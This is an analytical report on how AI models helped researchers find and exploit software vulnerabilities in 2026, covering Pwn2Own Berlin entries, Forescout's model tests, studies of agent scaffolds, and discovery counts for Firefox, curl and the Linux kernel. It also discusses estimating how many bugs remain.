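Two of the Berlin winners have described how they worked and what they used AI for. Valentina Palmiotti won $50,000 for an attack on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and $20,000 for one on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Dustin Childs interviewed her at the contest for The CyberWire, which published the conversation in June 2026. DEVCORE, the overall winner, issued a press release four days after the contest ended.

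Palmiotti started learning security research in 2017 and has developed exploits since about 2020. In spring 2026 she bought a one-month subscription to Claude Code after the release of Opus 4.6 made her curious. Her post about the subscription annoyed some people. She told Childs that her method wasn't very complex, but that it involved more than just asking Claude for a zero-day.

### How Palmiotti got Claude to find bugs

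She began by testing whether Claude could write an exploit. She chose a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the timing of operations that run at the same time. She already had a private exploit for it, so the answer could not have been in Claude's training data. She gave Claude no help, and it "failed pretty miserably", although she was impressed by how far it got.

Heelan's agents had succeeded on QuickJS with the older Opus 4.5, probably because that bug behaved more predictably. A correct exploit for a race condition can still fail many times because of timing, so an agent learns less from each failed attempt.

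Palmiotti then had Claude look for new bugs in a very large program. She had studied the program before and was confident it had problems. She prepared separate instructions for each class of bug, based on her own method, on how to look for it and which patterns to watch for. The results were mixed.

The big improvement came when she gave Claude an oracle to check suspected bugs and told it to show her only the ones it had proved. Claude then worked without her and reported a few real bugs.

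She did not name the program or describe the oracle, but she was answering a question about her NVIDIA entry, so that bug was presumably among the finds. The Container Toolkit lets programs in containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors. According to Trend Micro, an attacker would first need some access to a container, and might then gain control of the host computer. An oracle works well for a target like this because a script can check whether a program inside the container has changed a file outside it.

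Palmiotti chose the target, supplied the method and set up the oracle, while Claude read the code, suggested possible bugs and tested them. Her account does not show how much each part mattered. She added the oracle last, after the instructions, so we don't know what Claude would have found with only the oracle and a one-line request. She also did not say who wrote the final NVIDIA exploit.

Palmiotti's choice of target may be the easiest part of her work to overlook. She looks for complicated code with many places that an attacker can reach, and reads about its past vulnerabilities to learn what could go wrong. She then looks for the same kinds of mistake elsewhere in the program. AFuzz automates this last step, but people chose the browser engines it searched. Palmiotti calls the rest of her selection process "Spidey sense". If it led her to a program with many undiscovered bugs, some of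 Claude's success came from her choice of that program.

### The bug that Claude dismissed

Claude was less helpful with the Red Hat bug, which it described to Palmiotti as "not exploitable in practice". She admits that this assessment had some merit.

The bug was a race condition that led to a use-after-free. To exploit it, an attacker had to fill the released memory with chosen data before the system used that memory again, which happened only about 13 processor instructions after the release. The system also keeps different kinds of data in separate pools of memory, and the attack had to move the released memory from one pool to another. Moving and filling the memory takes far longer than 13 instructions.

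Exploit developers have ways to make such a gap last longer, and Palmiotti thinks Claude reached its conclusion because it lacked information about some of them. She set the bug aside and looked for a better one, but kept feeling she could make the first one work. Her exploit succeeded on the second attempt on stage.

Her own skill was clearly decisive here, regardless of who found the bug, which is unclear from the interview. A beginner would probably have believed Claude and moved on. But Claude's mistake looks more like missing knowledge than bad reasoning, since its verdict was sensible for anyone who did not know those techniques. A newer model, or Claude with a page of instructions from Palmiotti, might have reached a different verdict.

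The case also shows a possible drawback of asking only for proven bugs. An agent that has to produce a working exploit will discard a bug like this one, while an agent that only needs a crash may keep it but will also report crashes that no attacker could use. On zlib, an OpenAI model dismissed a crash as unreachable in practice, and Trail of Bits treated this as good judgement, but someone has to decide which of these dismissals to trust.

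### DEVCORE with and without AI

Orange Tsai won DEVCORE's two largest prizes, both for exploiting Microsoft products. The Zero Day Initiative paid $200,000 for a chain of three bugs that took over an Exchange mail server and $175,000 for a chain of four that escaped the Edge browser's sandbox. The two prizes made up almost three-quarters of the team's winnings.

According to DEVCORE, the Exchange discovery took one week. The company describes AI as a "supporting tool" and says it used AI on selected targets to analyse code and check demonstrations of bugs. It gives most of the credit to Tsai's years of research on Exchange, which DEVCORE had already broken into at Pwn2Own in 2021. In its press release, DEVCORE does not name the model or estimate how long the work would have taken without one, so the one-week figure does not show how much AI contributed.

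DEVCORE found the four Edge bugs entirely by hand. All were logic bugs, which are hard to find automatically. A complete chain is easy to test by checking whether it escapes the sandbox. But each bug in the chain may look harmless on its own, so an agent that reports only proven bugs could discard all four.

DEVCORE does not report trying a model on Edge, so it is unknown whether one would have failed. The comparison with Exchange is also weak, because the targets and bugs were different. But the Edge win shows that in May 2026 experts could still find some of the contest's most valuable bugs without AI.

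Tsai believes that finding such bugs still requires skilled researchers to guide AI. His results are consistent with this, but he is a skilled researcher himself. The same press release promotes a DEVCORE service that sells its researchers' expertise.

### Does it take an expert?

Childs asked Palmiotti whether she agreed that a skilled researcher with an agent does much better than a complete beginner who asks for a zero-day, and whether she had seen this herself. She answered "Not yet", which could mean that she had not seen it or that beginners could not yet succeed. She said AI was certainly lowering the bar, but she thinks experienced people are for now in a "sweet spot" where AI can multiply their productivity many times.

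An attempt from January 2026, shortly before Opus 4.6 came out, shows what can go wrong without that experience. A computer scientist who had published security research but had never earned a bug bounty spent a weekend using Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities in programs already installed on their computer. Claude reported as a vulnerability that one image tool could overwrite existing files, but the tool has an option for that purpose.

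Claude then wrote an attack on a small script, ran it and reported that it worked. However, the attack required control over a setting that tells the script where to load its code from, and anyone who controls that setting can already run whatever they like. When the researcher told Claude to try harder, it found a way around what it called a security check. According to the manual, the option Claude was describing only tests whether something is an ordinary file.

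Claude tested both attacks and they ran as it intended, but it was wrong about what the script was supposed to forbid. Telling an agent to verify its findings is therefore not enough if the agent also decides what counts as a vulnerability. Palmiotti would have been better placed to notice this kind of mistake, and her oracle may have prevented it.

Skill did not guarantee success either. Traxler (2025), in *You are the Blackboard*, describes preparing for Zeroday Cloud, a contest that the security company Wiz announced in October 2025. Contestants had to take control of widely used cloud software without logging in. Traxler, an experienced researcher at the security company Vectra AI, narrowed the search in several steps:

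1. The contest rules limited the targets to 20 open-source projects.
2. Traxler considered only code that an attacker could reach without logging in.
3. A conventional code scanner produced dozens or even hundreds of warnings for each project.
4. Traxler kept the warnings that might lead to an attacker running commands, such as code that executes text as a program.
5. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the data in each suspicious line back to its source, to see whether an attacker could control it.

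The two models had opposite faults. Gemini tended to dismiss a possible bug too soon, for example because the data came from a configuration file. Claude nearly always suggested there might be a vulnerability somewhere, and often went off topic. Traxler compared their answers, challenged both and chose which leads to follow.

After a couple of weeks, this had reduced millions of lines of code to three flawed lines. None of them met the contest's goal, although Traxler reports finding some previously unknown problems. Traxler did much of the work that Palmiotti later left to an agent and its oracle. Traxler's models were also older, so the difference in results may have little to do with the two researchers' skills.

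The bug hunter Xclow3n had more mixed results in spring 2026. YesWeHack's *‘AI a force multiplier not a replacement’, small vs large models* reports that he tried four AI-assisted approaches over a week. With one, he confirmed 14 vulnerabilities in a single target in 20 minutes, while another found nothing useful. He could not exploit most of his findings, and he says his own judgement made the difference every time. YesWeHack runs a platform for human bug hunters, so it has an interest in this view.

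### "Without complex prompts"

The security company Forescout reached a different conclusion in April 2026. It said that the most capable models it had tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts, so inexperienced attackers could use these models.

Forescout first studied this question in 2025, when 55% of 50 models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at writing exploits. In 2026 it gave eight newer models the same four exercises, with prompts that imitated an inexperienced attacker. The models now ran as agents with access to a shell and analysis tools. All eight found the bugs in two short pieces of code. Four wrote a working exploit for a simple program, and only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also exploited a harder one.

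The claim about complex prompts is based on these exercises, which are small and come from public collections. Forescout also tested the models on OpenNDS, real software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. It chose an old version in which its researchers had found serious bugs by hand, and removed some functions with easier bugs. Each model had five runs to find a critical flaw that would let an attacker run commands.

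| Model | Exercises exploited, of 2 | OpenNDS runs that succeeded, of 5 | OpenNDS runs counted as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 (refused) | 0 | 1 |

Kimi K2.5 did as well as Opus 4.6 on the exercises but failed every time on OpenNDS, so Forescout's headline claim holds for only one of the two models on realistic code. Across all eight models, five runs succeeded and 28 produced false positives. Forescout's researchers could tell the successes from the false positives because they knew the code. A beginner would have had to work out which reports to believe, even with Opus 4.6.

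Still, the successes with Opus 4.6 are evidence against the view that beginners can't find anything. Two of its runs rediscovered a published bug, which it may have remembered from training. The third found a new bug, missed by Forescout's own experts, that lets an attacker run commands. That run's prompt asked only for a certain kind of serious bug and gave much less guidance than Palmiotti's instructions, although experts had again chosen the program.

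Forescout's results also suggest that guidance during a run can help. In 2025, a researcher working step by step with Gemini 2.5 Pro got a working exploit for the harder exercise. The newer Gemini 3 Pro failed the same exercise on its own. Forescout saw the model get sidetracked by small typing errors in its commands until it abandoned its plan, and thinks the researcher's corrections may have prevented this in 2025.

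Stronger models might need less of this help. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This is the most direct evidence that a beginner can succeed, but Anthropic does not say how many engineers tried and failed. People who build software at an AI company are also far from typical beginners.

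Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic is an in-between case. He is a security researcher, but according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he had never found a remotely exploitable heap buffer overflow in the Linux kernel until he used Claude Code, and he now has several. He knew how to organise a search and check its results, so his experience suggests that a model can replace knowledge of a particular target more easily than a general understanding of security.

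### Do better models make scaffolds obsolete?

If models can supply more of the expertise, they may also need less from their scaffolds, the software around them. In her interview, Palmiotti said that Anthropic's next product made some startups' scaffolds obsolete, but that her own results with the same model improved greatly once she gave it an oracle.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public. They used an open-source scaffold that selects suspicious files, has an agent investigate them and then asks the same model to check its findings. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one accompanied by a map of how the program's functions connect. The detailed prompt listed categories of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false positives, much as an expert might. They weighted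 each find by its severity.

| Model | Gain from the detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small model | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% |

The gain from detailed guidance shrinks as the models get stronger, and for GPT-5.5 it is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. We would expect this if stronger models had already learned what the guidance contains. Even the minimal version kept the file selection, the agent's tools and the final check, so the experiment doesn't show that a strong model can do without a scaffold. GPT-5.5 also made fewer false reports with the guidance, which would save a person time even if the number of real bugs stayed the same.

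The same study counted 265 confirmed security flaws across 24 combinations of models and agent software. No single combination found more than 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model. So a scaffold that combines several models could remain useful even if none of them needs much guidance.

Tests on ordinary programming seem to contradict each other about the effect of scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a simple scaffold with three alternatives, using four models on 58 series of programming requests. None of the alternatives improved any model's success rate, and success rates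 clearly declined in five of the 12 comparisons.

These results are consistent if a poor scaffold can hurt performance a lot, while an elaborate one performs only slightly better than a good simple one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, similarly finds that a small scaffold with well-chosen tools performs almost as well as a full-featured one.

Some models and scaffolds were still poorly matched in September 2026. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max, like Kimi-K2.6, did far worse outside Claude Code. With feedback, it succeeded 30.0% of the time in Claude Code, 13.3% in its maker's own scaffold and 1.7% in OpenAI's Codex. They tested the stronger Qwen3.8-Max in only one scaffold, so their results don't show whether better models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

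Forescout's work on OpenNDS shows how a scaffold can both help and limit a search. After testing simple prompts, its researchers used RAPTOR, a set of Claude Code agents that start from the warnings of conventional code scanners. RAPTOR produced 72 warnings on the latest version of OpenNDS and rejected 66 of them. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four. The last two were new vulnerabilities.

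RAPTOR missed the command flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a simple prompt, although the latest version of OpenNDS still contained it. The scanners could not follow data from the C code into the shell scripts, so they never flagged the flaw for RAPTOR's agents. Forescout found another flaw of this type only after adding its own rules and refining the prompts. An expert's scaffold can therefore cause a model to miss flaws if it limits the search to what older tools can detect.

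The debate would be clearer if people distinguished between the parts of a scaffold. Advice about common bugs is likely to become obsolete, because a better model will already know it. An oracle, which runs the program to check whether a bug is real, should stay useful because even a very capable model can be wrong, and running the program gives it information that isn't in the source code. Anthropic's changes fit this distinction, since by the time of Mythos Preview it had cut its instructions to a paragraph but kept the final check. A future model might build its own oracle, as Trail of Bits' model built fuzz harnesses for zlib. That would make the scaffold's author less important, but the check would still be needed.

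### What a controlled trial would vary

Winners' accounts leave out most of the information needed to measure skill. Childs chose Palmiotti because she had used AI to win, but few teams in Berlin worked without AI, so contestants who failed may have used similar methods. Neither Palmiotti nor DEVCORE reports how many suspected bugs they rejected or how much computing power they used. Palmiotti says her work would have taken much longer without Claude, but she could not repeat the same work without it to check.

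A trial could separate the influences that these accounts mix together:

| What to vary | Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Beginners or experienced researchers | The value of skill |
| Model | None, an older one or a newer one | What AI adds, and whether skill matters less as it improves |
| Target | Assigned or chosen by the participant | The value of "Spidey sense" |
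| Instructions | A plain request or an expert's written method | Whether an expert can pass on a method |
| Oracle | None or a ready-made check | The value of automatic proof |

Testing every combination with a model would take 32 groups, plus the groups that work without one, so a realistic trial would keep most of these factors fixed. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a smaller crossover trial on repairing vulnerabilities, in which each participant works both with and without a model. The trial compares people with themselves, so differences in skill distort the result less. The researchers expect that AI may speed up repairs but also lead to superficial ones that pass ordinary tests and leave the program insecure.

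A similar trial of bug finding would be harder to run. Nobody can search for the same bug twice without remembering the first search, so each participant would need several programs of similar difficulty, with bugs that no model could have seen in training. Real discoveries are also rare. If an expert finds one serious bug a month, most one-day sessions will end with nothing, whatever help the person has. Planting bugs would solve that problem, but would leave much of the skill of choosing a target untested.

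Researchers could start with Palmiotti's set-up, giving her instructions and oracle to a group of beginners working on the program she chose. If the beginners found about as many bugs as she did, her skill would have mattered mainly in preparing the search. Researchers could then run the same agent with the oracle but without her instructions. If it did just as well, most of her contribution would have been the target and the oracle.

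## Scanning the same software again: Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel

Palmiotti told The CyberWire that AI's finds are "asymptotic", depending on the target, which implies that the total number of bugs found grows more and more slowly as it approaches a limit. For one tool and code that never changes, she is almost certainly right, because the total cannot exceed the number of bugs that the tool has some chance of finding. But developers keep adding code, and a new model may find bugs that its predecessors had no chance of finding, so the limit moves. Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel are good places to check how close searchers are to that limit, because people have been searching all three with one AI tool after another.

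### Firefox: from 22 vulnerabilities to 271

In early 2026 Anthropic's red team used Claude to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, then worked with Mozilla's engineers to extend the search to the rest of the browser. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the search found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Some of the minor bugs were of a kind that fuzzers often find, but Claude also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered, in a browser that people had been fuzzing and reviewing for decades.

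Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, and later switched to Mythos Preview. As in Anthropic's own searches, each agent started from one file. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the newer model with 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, which came out in April. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

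April's releases fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same scaffold | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 with the original 22 and concludes that Mythos Preview found more than twelve times as many. The arithmetic is correct, but it is misleading as a comparison of models because the scaffold, the team running it and probably the amount of code searched had changed too. Mozilla attributes the improvement to more capable models and to better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. We can infer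 that Firefox still had many bugs left to find in February, since even a better scaffold could only find bugs that were already there.

Many of these bugs were old. One had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, occurred when a table on a web page had more than 65,535 rows. The FFmpeg bug and one that AFuzz found in V8 involved the same limit.

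Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes a certain kind of memory error, without building an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it. Many of the published examples also assume that the attacker has already taken over the part of Firefox that displays web pages. The bugs are real, though. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security that the team had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total.

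In one area, Mozilla saw the search reach a limit. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Instead of fixing these bugs one by one, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. In its logs, Mozilla saw the agents try this route many times and fail. Unlike repeated scanning and patching, a design change can remove a whole group of bugs, including ones that nobody has found.

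### Firefox after April

Other people kept finding bugs in Firefox. In its August advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding at least two high-impact memory-safety bugs. In November, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had begun distributing fixes.

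Three different organisations or teams found the 22, 271 and 81 flaws, using different models and unknown budgets, so we can't treat the counts as a single curve that rises and then falls. The 81 may include flaws in code that Mozilla wrote after April, and they may be more or less serious than the earlier ones. The 81 do show that Mozilla's own scanning had left a substantial number of bugs for someone else to find.

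Mozilla has also changed how it counts security bugs. Firefox 150 included fixes for 316 internally reported bugs, which Mozilla published under three CVE numbers. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself. They add that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, but warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The jump in Firefox's CVE numbers over 2026 therefore comes partly from the change in counting.

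### curl: small scans and a rising total

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C code. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed accounts of the reports it receives. In the months before May 2026, the project had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. They led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, and related posts recount.

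Someone with access to Mythos Preview then scanned curl for Stenberg. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three others were false positives that described behaviour curl already documents, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also found about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

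Later searches had similarly modest results, with one exception.

| Search in 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 (low) |
| A Trail of Bits engineer, one week, June | 22 issues | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic researcher with OSS Scanner, September | 1 vulnerability | 1 (high) |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 (all low) |

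The June figures come from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. He presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models, because the work was part of a collaboration between the two companies. OSS Scanner is Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects.

Taken one at a time, most of these searches look like a plateau. Stenberg wrote in May that finding new bugs in curl was slowly becoming harder because its developers had fixed the many easy ones that the first tools found. AISLE gave the same reason why Mythos Preview found a single bug, saying in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek that curl's easy bugs were "long gone" and that the remaining ones were in places such as old protocols and easily forgotten code.

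Curl's total suggests the opposite. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts. As of May, it had published 188 in its whole history. The four searches in the table account for only eight of the 81. Many of the others came from outside reports, which in May were arriving at more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports the project received in the preceding few months.

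Single scans can each find few bugs while the total is high if different people, models and prompts find different bugs. AISLE's tests with several models suggest that they do.

### The bug that the first scan missed

The September find is the best argument against assuming that code has no bugs because a scan found none. The May report stated that Mythos Preview had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, and listed HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic, among the areas covered. Four months later, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a use-after-free, a type of memory-safety bug, in how curl uploads files over HTTP/2.

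A malicious server could exploit this bug to run its own code on the computer that was uploading the file. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely outside a laboratory, because the upload must be about the right size and memory must be arranged in a particular way. Still, the bug was the first curl vulnerability rated "high" since October 2023. The first scan missed it, unless developers introduced it after May.

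The tool changed here too, and Stenberg does not know exactly which model OSS Scanner uses. A better model, a different scaffold or simply another try may explain the result.

### Why curl's monthly figures mislead

On 12 June curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. The release after that, in early September, fixed only nine, and the mid-October release fixed 22. From these numbers alone, discovery might seem to have slowed over the summer and then recovered.

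The numbers correspond to the maintainers' working hours at least as closely as to the supply of bugs. curl's maintainers were exhausted, so they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg expected a rush of saved-up reports when they reopened, with more duplicates than usual. The October release also came two weeks earlier than planned because of the HTTP/2 bug.

curl's definition of a vulnerability has become narrower too. Its team judged that 41 of the 45 claims in November described real problems, but that only five were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were "just bugs". That is a confirmation rate of 11%, compared with the 15% to 16% that daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) gives for the spring. But the project had deliberately raised its standard for the lowest severity level since the spring, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities then.

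Stenberg has a good reason for the stricter standard. Applications can combine curl's many options and protocols in an almost infinite number of ways, and AI tools keep finding strange combinations that misbehave but that people are unlikely to use. If each of these counted as a vulnerability, the supply might never noticeably shrink, even if curl were running low on serious bugs. Palmiotti's ceiling therefore depends on how serious a flaw has to be to count, as well as on the target.

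### The Linux kernel's duplicate reports

Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, described a similar flood in March 2026. Security reports to the kernel's developers had risen at least elevenfold, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the reports were correct, and different people had begun to report the same bugs.

"Correct" is a looser standard than curl's. If it means that a report describes a real problem, 41 of the 45 claims that curl received in November were correct too. Tarreau's account shows that reports of real problems had increased enormously, but not how many of those problems an attacker could use.

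The figures also end in March. OpenAI gave more recent numbers for Linux in November, when it said GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and written 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater privileges. These bugs were already known, since EconoTimes contrasts them with the new ones in Firefox. The results are evidence about exploitation, but they don't show how many undiscovered bugs the kernel still contains.

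The duplicates are more informative, but like the collisions at Pwn2Own, they could mean either that few bugs are left or that everyone is searching the same way.

### Estimating what remains from the overlap

Ecologists have the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With bugs, suppose that a first search finds n₁, a second finds n₂, and m of them are the same. If the program contains N bugs, the first search found a share of n₁/N. When the searches are independent, the first search should also have found about that share of the second search's bugs:

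m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁n₂/m

For example, suppose one search finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, with five in common. The first search found a third of the second search's bugs, so its 20 bugs are probably about a third of the total. This gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two searches found 30 different bugs between them, so about 30 remain.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. One more shared bug would lower it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

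A larger problem is that two searches with the same model are not independent in the way the formula requires, even if neither run can see the other's results, because both tend to find the bugs that are easy for that model. The invented program from the discovery-curve example has 50 easy bugs (a 0.5 chance per run) and 50 hard ones (0.01). Two runs will find 25.5 bugs each on average and share about 12.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 25.5 × 25.5 / 12.5, or about 52 bugs instead of 100, because the estimate leaves out almost all the hard ones.

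When two searches have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. If the second tool finds the hard bugs half the time and the easy ones once in a hundred runs, it also finds 25.5 bugs on average, but the two tools share only about 0.5. The estimate rises to 1,300 for a program with 100 bugs. A small overlap between a fuzzer and a model that reads code may therefore mean only that they find different kinds of bugs.

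Tarreau reported a trend, not the three numbers that the formula needs. Even with those numbers, an estimate for Linux would probably be too low, because many of the people reporting bugs are likely to use the same few models. They also respond to the same hints. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, an "army" of researchers gives them to AI models to look for similar mistakes. Researchers who find the same bug this way have not sampled the whole program independently.

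Slow repairs also increase the overlap. If a bug stays open for two months instead of two days, other researchers have more time to report it again, regardless of how many other bugs remain. Palmiotti thinks AI is already finding bugs faster than vendors can patch them.

For Firefox and curl, each later search started after developers had fixed many of the earlier finds. A fixed bug can't be found again, so the overlap between searches is close to zero however few bugs are left. A sound estimate of how many remain would require two quite different searches of the same frozen version, with someone merging the duplicates before anything is fixed. Neither project has published such a test, although Mozilla's scaffold would suit one well because it can switch between models.

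### Ten thousand disclosures a month

The broadest available count is Google's monthly total of disclosures for all software, which doubled between January and July 2026. In August it reached 10,740, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That was only 2.5% more than in July, which could look like the start of a plateau.

But before a flaw is disclosed, someone has to find and report it, a maintainer has to check it and usually fix it, and an organisation has to assign it a CVE number. If any of these steps is at full capacity, the monthly total of disclosures will level off even if researchers keep finding more flaws. There are signs of a backlog. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in an August comment quoted by Willison that GitHub now took three to four weeks to assign a number, up from two or three days. His project had received about 20 security reports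 in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. He said about three-quarters contained something that needed attention.

Changes in how bugs are published can also raise the total. If Mozilla had published the 316 internal bugs in Firefox 150 separately, that release would have added more than 300 to the month's count without anyone finding another bug. The total covers all software, so it can keep rising as people scan neglected programs for the first time, even if discoveries have levelled off in every heavily searched program.

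Google's count of vulnerabilities exploited in actual attacks rose more slowly, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. This count omits attacks that nobody has noticed, but it does not depend on how quickly maintainers work through their reports.

### Will the bugs run out?

Mozilla's leaders have been the boldest in predicting that bugs will run out. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's story on the 271 bugs. In *Mozilla Used Anthropic’s Mythos to Find and Fix 271 Bugs in Firefox*, apparently an unofficial copy of a magazine article, he suggests that more advanced models may find "a few things here or there" but that Firefox has "rounded the curve". If OpenAI's figure of 81 is right, that was too optimistic. Mozilla's engineers were more cautious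 in May, when they wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

Mozilla's earlier comparison with fuzzing is a better argument for depletion. New fuzzers exposed a large backlog of bugs that earlier methods had missed, and the rate of discovery fell once developers had worked through it. Mozilla expected AI to uncover a similar backlog. The comparison also shows the limits of the forecast, because Firefox still had hundreds of bugs after fuzzers had found most of what they could.

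Joseph Thacker, who helped build an automated bug hunter, expects fewer submissions next year. He may be right, but a drop wouldn't necessarily mean that software is nearly bug-free. Submissions also fall when projects stop paying for them, as curl did, when projects reject minor flaws, or when they run the same models themselves and fix the bugs they find before outsiders can report them. That last practice would remove bugs, but only those that current models can find.

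When Stenberg announced new rules for reports in the autumn, he wrote that he saw no end to the flood of reports and did not expect it to shrink for at least several months. Willison noted in November that PostgreSQL, a widely used database, had released its 2026 version two months later than usual, mainly because its developers had so many security issues to deal with.

New code is one source of new bugs. Developers make about 11 changes a day to curl, and some inevitably introduce mistakes. But the curl project already uses AI to review proposed changes, and Mozilla planned to scan every change to Firefox with it as the change arrived. If such checks work well, most new bugs that today's models can find will never reach a release.

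Better models are harder to guard against because they can find bugs in code that has passed every earlier check. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that attackers will never again be able to use the bugs Mozilla fixed, but that future models will be more capable than Mythos Preview. He expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, since AI should also learn to write safer code. In the short term he expects more danger, because many systems never receive the fixes.

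The age of each newly found bug would help to separate these explanations. curl's advisories list the versions each bug affects, which shows roughly when a developer introduced it. If later scans mostly find bugs from the past few months, the backlog of old bugs is probably shrinking while new code adds new ones. If they keep finding bugs that are ten or twenty years old, like some of those in Firefox, better searches are still finding bugs that all earlier ones missed.
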